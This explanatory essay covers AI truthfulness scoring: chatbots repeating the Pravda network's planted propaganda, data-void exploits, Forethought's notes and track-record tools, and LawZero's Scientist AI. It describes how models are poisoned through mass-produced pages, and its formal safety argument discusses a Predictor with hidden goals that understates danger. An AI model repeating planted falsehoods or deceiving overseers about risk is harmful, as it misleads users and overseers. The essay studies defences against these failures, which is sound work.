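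Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions. The most serious problem was that models sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, even when it affected people's rights or benefits. Outdated information could also cause a truthfulness scorer to reject a true claim. If the Arden Bridge reopened in August and the scorer found only the closure notice from March, it would mark "the bridge is open" as false.

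Several models also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. For example, "prescriptions are free" is true in Wales, but most working-age adults in England pay for theirs. A scorer therefore has to establish where and when a claim is meant to apply before giving a verdict.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found similar problems in answers about American elections. About 12% of the answers could have misled a voter in a way that mattered, and another 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for election day.

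Asking every day also revealed inconsistent answers that a single test would miss. If a model answers a question correctly on 80% of days, asking once has a 20% chance of catching a wrong answer, while asking every day for a week has a 79% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8⁷). A web page's score could also change overnight even if the page and the facts stayed the same. But 22 questions are too few to estimate a model's general accuracy, however often they are repeated.

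### Planted pages and missing ones

A scorer that treats each page as independent evidence is easy to mislead with mass-produced pages. Suppose 40 websites copy one invented story, and two reporters independently find it false. Then 40 of 42 pages (95%) support the story, but only one of the three original sources does. A model that reads the top nine search results can be misled in the same way, even without counting pages, if eight of the nine are copies. Tracing copies to their origin and treating them as one source removes the advantage of publishing in bulk.

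The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, the sites republish material from Russian state media and influencers instead of writing their own. NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, spreading 207 false claims.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard believes the network's purpose is to get falsehoods into AI models, either through their training data or through the pages they find when they search. Researchers call this grooming.

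Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer a different explanation. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may use a bad source because it finds nothing better. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all of its prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

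Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 and repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 answers, usually without endorsing the claim. All 34 were responses to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had barely covered, rather than to prompts about claims that reliable outlets had widely debunked. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for both kinds of prompt.

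This is good evidence that Pravda's articles have little influence when better sources are available, but weaker evidence against planting. Only three of the 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims, and a propagandist who planted pages about obscure subjects would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) treats planting pages about obscure subjects as a form of attack. Its researchers invented 90 harmless claims and used 56 of them to test what happens when someone deliberately fills a void.

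Other evidence suggests that both unreliable pages and a lack of reliable ones make answers less accurate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that AI systems gave less factual answers when they retrieved articles from state media. In NPR's experiment, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to refute a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or the stories it failed on may have had little other coverage.

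Abu-Fadel reports a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, in which models rejected false stories 93% of the time if a certified fact-checker had covered them and 76% if none had. Fact-checkers may choose stories that already have more coverage, so their work may not explain the whole gap. Full Fact's before-and-after questions avoid that problem because they test the same claims both times, although other outlets could also have covered those claims in between.

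A more direct test would change the pages a model can find. Researchers could ask it the same question with the planted pages removed, with a reliable article added, and with both changes. If removing the planted pages were enough to stop the error, they would know the pages had caused it. They could also turn off search. A model that still repeated the falsehood must have learned it in training, and better search results might not fully correct the error.

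If planted falsehoods are the main problem, developers should keep known propaganda networks out of training data and search results, and detect copies so that thousands of them count as one source. Blocking known websites is only a partial defence because propagandists can set up new ones or impersonate a real magazine.

If the main problem is a shortage of good information, blocking bad pages would leave the scorer with nothing to read. Reporters and fact-checkers would need to publish more on neglected subjects, preferably before a false story spreads. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search engines warn users when a query falls into a data void and pass the warning on to chatbots. A scorer could abstain when it receives this warning, which would also protect it from planted pages in the first hour of a story, before anyone has identified them or published a correction.

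## Two proposals for judging truth across the web

A fact-check or a warning about thin coverage helps only the readers who see it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes showing such information to people as they browse. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) outlines five tools, three of which are directly relevant to scoring: notes beside misleading content on any website, track records for people and organisations, and a way to trace a claim back to its evidence. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, has a more radical plan to train a new kind of model that estimates whether a statement is true instead of predicting what people would write.

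### Notes and evidence trails on any page

Forethought's first tool would extend Community Notes from X to the rest of the web. An AI system would write a note about a questionable claim, and the note would appear on a small card in the reader's browser. On X, contributors rate a note before it appears. In Forethought's design, a model predicts whether a broad range of readers will find the note helpful, so the note can appear immediately and readers' actual reactions come later. That would help with fresh news, but a persuasive note with a mistake would also reach its first readers before anyone had objected.

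The tracing tool would split a document into claims, mark each one as new or borrowed, and follow the citations back to the original data. If an author cites nothing, the tool would estimate where the claim came from. It would then score every source in the chain, adjusting for circular citations and conflicts of interest. If 40 websites repeat one invented post about the Arden Bridge, the tool should trace all 40 back to that post.

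Longer trails are more likely to contain a mistake, though. If each link is 95% accurate and errors are independent, only 77% of five-link trails would be entirely right. Forethought acknowledges that errors could accumulate, and that the tool may be of little use until it covers a lot of material. It suggests starting with parts that are useful on their own. A good candidate, from another of its sketches, is a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

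### Track records by topic

A source rating gives one score to a whole outlet. Forethought's "reliability tracking" would rate a person or organisation separately for different kinds of claim, in four steps:

1. Collect the speaker's past public statements.
2. Take a sample of claims, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. Have a language model compare the factual claims with primary sources and the predictions with what happened, and check whether the speaker kept the promises on time.
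4. Combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, and let readers inspect and adjust the method.

The system could also look for differences between topics. Suppose an invented councillor has made 60 claims that someone could check.

| | Claims | Held up |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about roads | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| Predictions of repair costs | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 60 | 44 (73%) |

Someone reading the councillor's latest cost forecast needs the 30% figure, and the 73% figure would mislead them. But a figure based on 20 claims has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and dividing the record into more topics leaves fewer claims in each. Forethought expects a meaningful record to require hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, so the method suits politicians and pundits better than people who rarely speak in public.

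Many claims are too vague to mark right or wrong. Forethought's best guess is to score each plausible meaning and take a weighted average. Suppose the councillor said the bridge would reopen "soon", and it reopened after five months. If "within three months" has a weight of 0.5, "within six months" 0.3 and "within a year" 0.2, the claim scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A colleague who said "within three months" scores 0, so averaging rewards vagueness. Showing how vague each speaker tends to be, next to the rating, would reduce the reward.

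For disputed topics, Forethought proposes either letting readers choose which sources they trust or labeling the topic as controversial. A reader who trusts only one party's newspapers would get ratings that favor that party. With the controversy label, a company with a bad safety record could pay for enough objections to make the topic look disputed, and so avoid a score.

Speakers could also game the ratings by sticking to safe claims or deleting old ones that turned out to be wrong. Forethought proposes keeping "counter-metrics", which record who makes interesting claims and who deletes things. Dated copies would catch most deletions, but interest is harder to measure because lurid falsehoods are interesting too. For predictions, a better measure would be how much more accurate a speaker is than a simple rule, such as always forecasting a dry day.

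A published formula is easier to game than a secret one. Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time in its proposed tests of AI models. Changing the methods used to rate speakers would make their ratings harder to audit, and Forethought thinks auditable methods are probably essential for trust. It also hopes that a transparent method would help defend against lawsuits from people with bad ratings.

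### The cost of a score

Forethought estimates that an AI system would write about 1,000 tokens to assess a post, including its reasoning about whether the post needs a note. With the high-quality models of late 2025, this would cost $0.01 to $0.10. The token count is a rough guess, and Forethought thinks 100 is probably too low and 10,000 too high. It also covers only output, so it leaves out the cost of processing any web pages the system reads.

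Another of the sketches, "rhetoric highlighting", would cost far more because it would flag misleading sentences in everything a person reads, as they read it. Forethought assumes 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page, and five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence. That comes to 3 million tokens an hour, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars.

Model prices change often, so the table gives costs at three prices that cover the range of these estimates. The last column assumes a track record of 500 claims at 5,000 tokens each. The cost for any current model is the number of tokens times its price per token.

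| Price per million tokens | One post | One annotated page | An hour of reading | One track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | $0.0003 | $0.03 | $1 | $0.83 |
| $10 | $0.01 | $1 | $30 | $25 |
| $100 | $0.10 | $10 | $300 | $250 |

Few people would pay $30 an hour to read annotated pages. But if 10,000 people read each page and share one set of annotations, the cost falls to 0.3 cents an hour per person. A track record is even easier to share, because one assessment of a politician can serve everyone who reads that politician's statements.

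Sharing scores among readers doesn't help much with pages that only a few people read, and these often contain claims nobody else has checked. Personal settings also make sharing less effective. If readers choose among ten sets of trusted sources, the system may have to compute ten scores for each page, though it could reuse much of the search.

Most posts don't need a note, so each helpful note costs much more than assessing a single post. In the largest feed for X's own AI writer, only about one post in 720 got a helpful note from it. At $0.01 to $0.10 a post, fully assessing every post in that feed would cost about $7 to $72 per helpful note. A cheap first filter, like the one X uses, would lower this considerably.

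### Scientist AI and "someone wrote X"

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, founded LawZero in 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. Its first job would be to judge whether the actions of other AI systems are likely to cause harm. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. This is very close to scoring a claim, although Scientist AI isn't a tool for scoring web pages. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the probability is 0.05.

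Before training, software would rewrite the text in one of two forms. It would state direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. It would record almost everything else as "someone wrote X", with the author, place and date. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society page from 2025 stating that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The rewritten text would be true because the society did state this, even if the claim itself is false.

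The Predictor then learns to explain the records using hidden statements that might account for what people wrote. Another component, the Explainer, proposes these statements, and the Predictor gives each a probability. The proposals must always include "X is true". Others could be that the author copied X, or that the author gains if readers believe it. After training, a user can ask about X in the factual form, which is a question about the world rather than about what a person would say.

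Suppose 1,000 web pages say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. With invented numbers, the reasoning might go as follows:

1. Before looking at any evidence, the Predictor gives the claim even odds, 1:1.
2. The best explanation for the pages is that their authors copied one another. The whole set is then only a little more informative than a single page. If it is twice as likely to exist when the claim is true, the odds become 2:1.
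3. Measurements show that the wall is several metres wide and that the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. If these results are 10,000 times as likely when the claim is false, the odds become 2:10,000, or a probability of 0.02%.

If the Predictor treated the pages as independent and doubled the odds for each, 14 pages would be enough to outweigh the measurements (2¹⁴ = 16,384). The form "someone wrote X" is therefore not sufficient unless the model also infers that the authors copied.

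Many political and historical claims can't be settled by measurement. Without the third step, the answer here would be 67% and would depend heavily on the starting odds and the model's assumptions about the authors.

Ordinary models already handle some of these cases. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said current models would start saying the Earth is flat if they saw it repeated often enough. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio largely agreed, and pointed instead to biases that most people share. If Scientist AI has an advantage, it should be easiest to see on false beliefs that most people hold.

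### The formal argument and its assumptions

Bengio and colleagues make one argument about accuracy and another about safety. The accuracy argument starts from the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the training records. Training must use an objective that is minimized only when the Predictor gives exactly these probabilities. With enough computing power, confident answers that the records don't support should become rare. At one setting of the paper's definition, an answer is overconfident if the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%.

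The proof assumes that the Predictor gets close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, and that assumption covers most of what one would want to know. The posterior can also be wrong if the records are poor. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it doesn't depend on the effects it will have, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken.

The safety argument concerns a Predictor that pursues a harmful goal of its own. To succeed, it would have to understate the danger on many related questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well. Training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it has no direct reason to find the rare dangerous ones. The result is a simple bound:

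> chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of fit, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small but doesn't measure either. The bound excludes misuse and honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, so it doesn't cover most of the errors that matter in a truthfulness scorer.

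Both arguments depend on the records. Bengio and colleagues assume that only true statements appear in the factual form, that the data is informative enough, and that nobody has selected it to steer the answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference. That is plausible if the errors are scattered, but if one record in a thousand were false and all the false ones concerned the same company, they could determine every answer about that company.

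The line between the two forms is also not entirely sharp. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but astronomers concluded this from many measurements, and the paper says elsewhere that scientific theories should count as things people have said. Somebody therefore has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to treat as verified facts.

Another assumption is that true explanations will win because one fact can account for many records. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a related idea on small, ordinary language models. The training text contained each mathematical problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share.

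When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the solutions. So the models showed no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood. They did prefer the truth to one false rule of a different kind, for reasons that remain unclear.

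These models didn't have Scientist AI's two forms or its training objective, so the result doesn't refute the proposal. It does make the factual records more important, because a model may reject a consistent set of falsehoods only if they conflict with something outside the set. One could repeat the experiment with the solutions marked "someone wrote X" and some program outputs entered as facts, and see whether the correct share rises.

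The paper sets requirements for the software that sorts the text but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain larger existing models, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. According to Be Giant's November 2026 essay *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero expects to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, the case for the approach's accuracy is almost entirely theoretical.

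### Objections and LawZero's replies

Wiblin doubted that a model could learn what "true" means from mathematics and program outputs and then apply it to psychology or politics. Bengio replied that the verified facts mainly teach the model the factual form, and that the model has to practise on every subject because "X is true" is always among the hidden statements. If this failed, he expects the model to give uncertain answers. A worse possibility is that the model could learn that "true" means "what respectable sources write" and confidently repeat their mistakes.

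Bengio has acknowledged a version of this risk. When asked at a conference which part might prove hardest, he answered that the meaning of the hidden statements might drift, and that he couldn't completely rule this out (Bengio, 2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*). The 2026 paper suggests tests for this drift, such as checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Those tests would catch incoherence, but a model that consistently repeated respectable opinion could pass them. A harder test would use claims that respectable opinion got wrong and later measurements settled, with a model whose training data ended before those measurements.

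At the same event, someone asked about attackers who plant false data. Bengio replied that text from the web enters only as "someone wrote X", so a planted page can't become a verified fact. This is an advantage over a model that treats web text as true. But an attacker could still publish thousands of pages that appear to come from independent witnesses, and the Predictor would have to detect the deception.

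*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would fail in the same ways as AI that pursues goals. LawZero answers with the rule that training never rewards consequences, though the paper concedes that hidden goals inside the network remain possible in principle. Wiblin's summary of the interview mentions another worry, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier models are advancing so fast. Bengio replies that it can use the same raw data and network designs as existing models, and that a limited version could serve as a safety check while the full one is being developed.

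### Who decides what counts as true

No design here removes human judgment. Each gives the decisive choices to different people.

| Design | Who has most influence over the verdict | Main protection | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on any page | Readers, and whoever trains the model that predicts their reactions | Readers' own ratings | Organise raters, or skew the predictions |
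| Track records | Whoever samples the claims and picks the primary sources | Readers can inspect each judgment and change the method | Sample an opponent's worst claims |
| Evidence trails | Whoever sets the rules for trusting sources | Public, dated records to which people can object | Favour friendly sources in the rules |
| Scientist AI | Whoever chooses the data, the verified facts and the starting assumptions | Strict rules for verified facts, and written explanations | Slip false records in among the verified facts |

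Errors would be easier to correct in Forethought's designs than in Scientist AI. If a track record wrongly marks a promise as broken, the speaker can point to the entry and an editor can change it. A false record in Scientist AI's training data could affect answers on many subjects, and removing its influence might require retraining the model. But Scientist AI doesn't depend on whether readers like an answer, so it could give an unpopular truth a high probability even if every camp would reject a note about it.

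Scientist AI would also give someone the power to withhold answers. Before releasing a probability, the system estimates the risk that the release would cause harm, and withholds the probability if that risk is above a threshold. Bengio says society should set the threshold. This makes sense for instructions on producing a toxin, but a government could also classify accurate reports about its own conduct as harmful. The system should therefore show readers whether it withheld an answer because of the risk of harm or because it found too little evidence.

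Bengio would like a coalition of democratic governments to control the most powerful AI, so that no single company or country does. Wiblin objected that the governments could cooperate against everyone else, or against their own citizens. If the coalition ran a system that judges truth, it could also publish its list of verified facts and let rival groups train smaller Predictors on lists of their own. This safeguard wouldn't depend on trusting the coalition. If the Predictors disagreed about a claim, readers would know the answer depended on who had chosen the facts.
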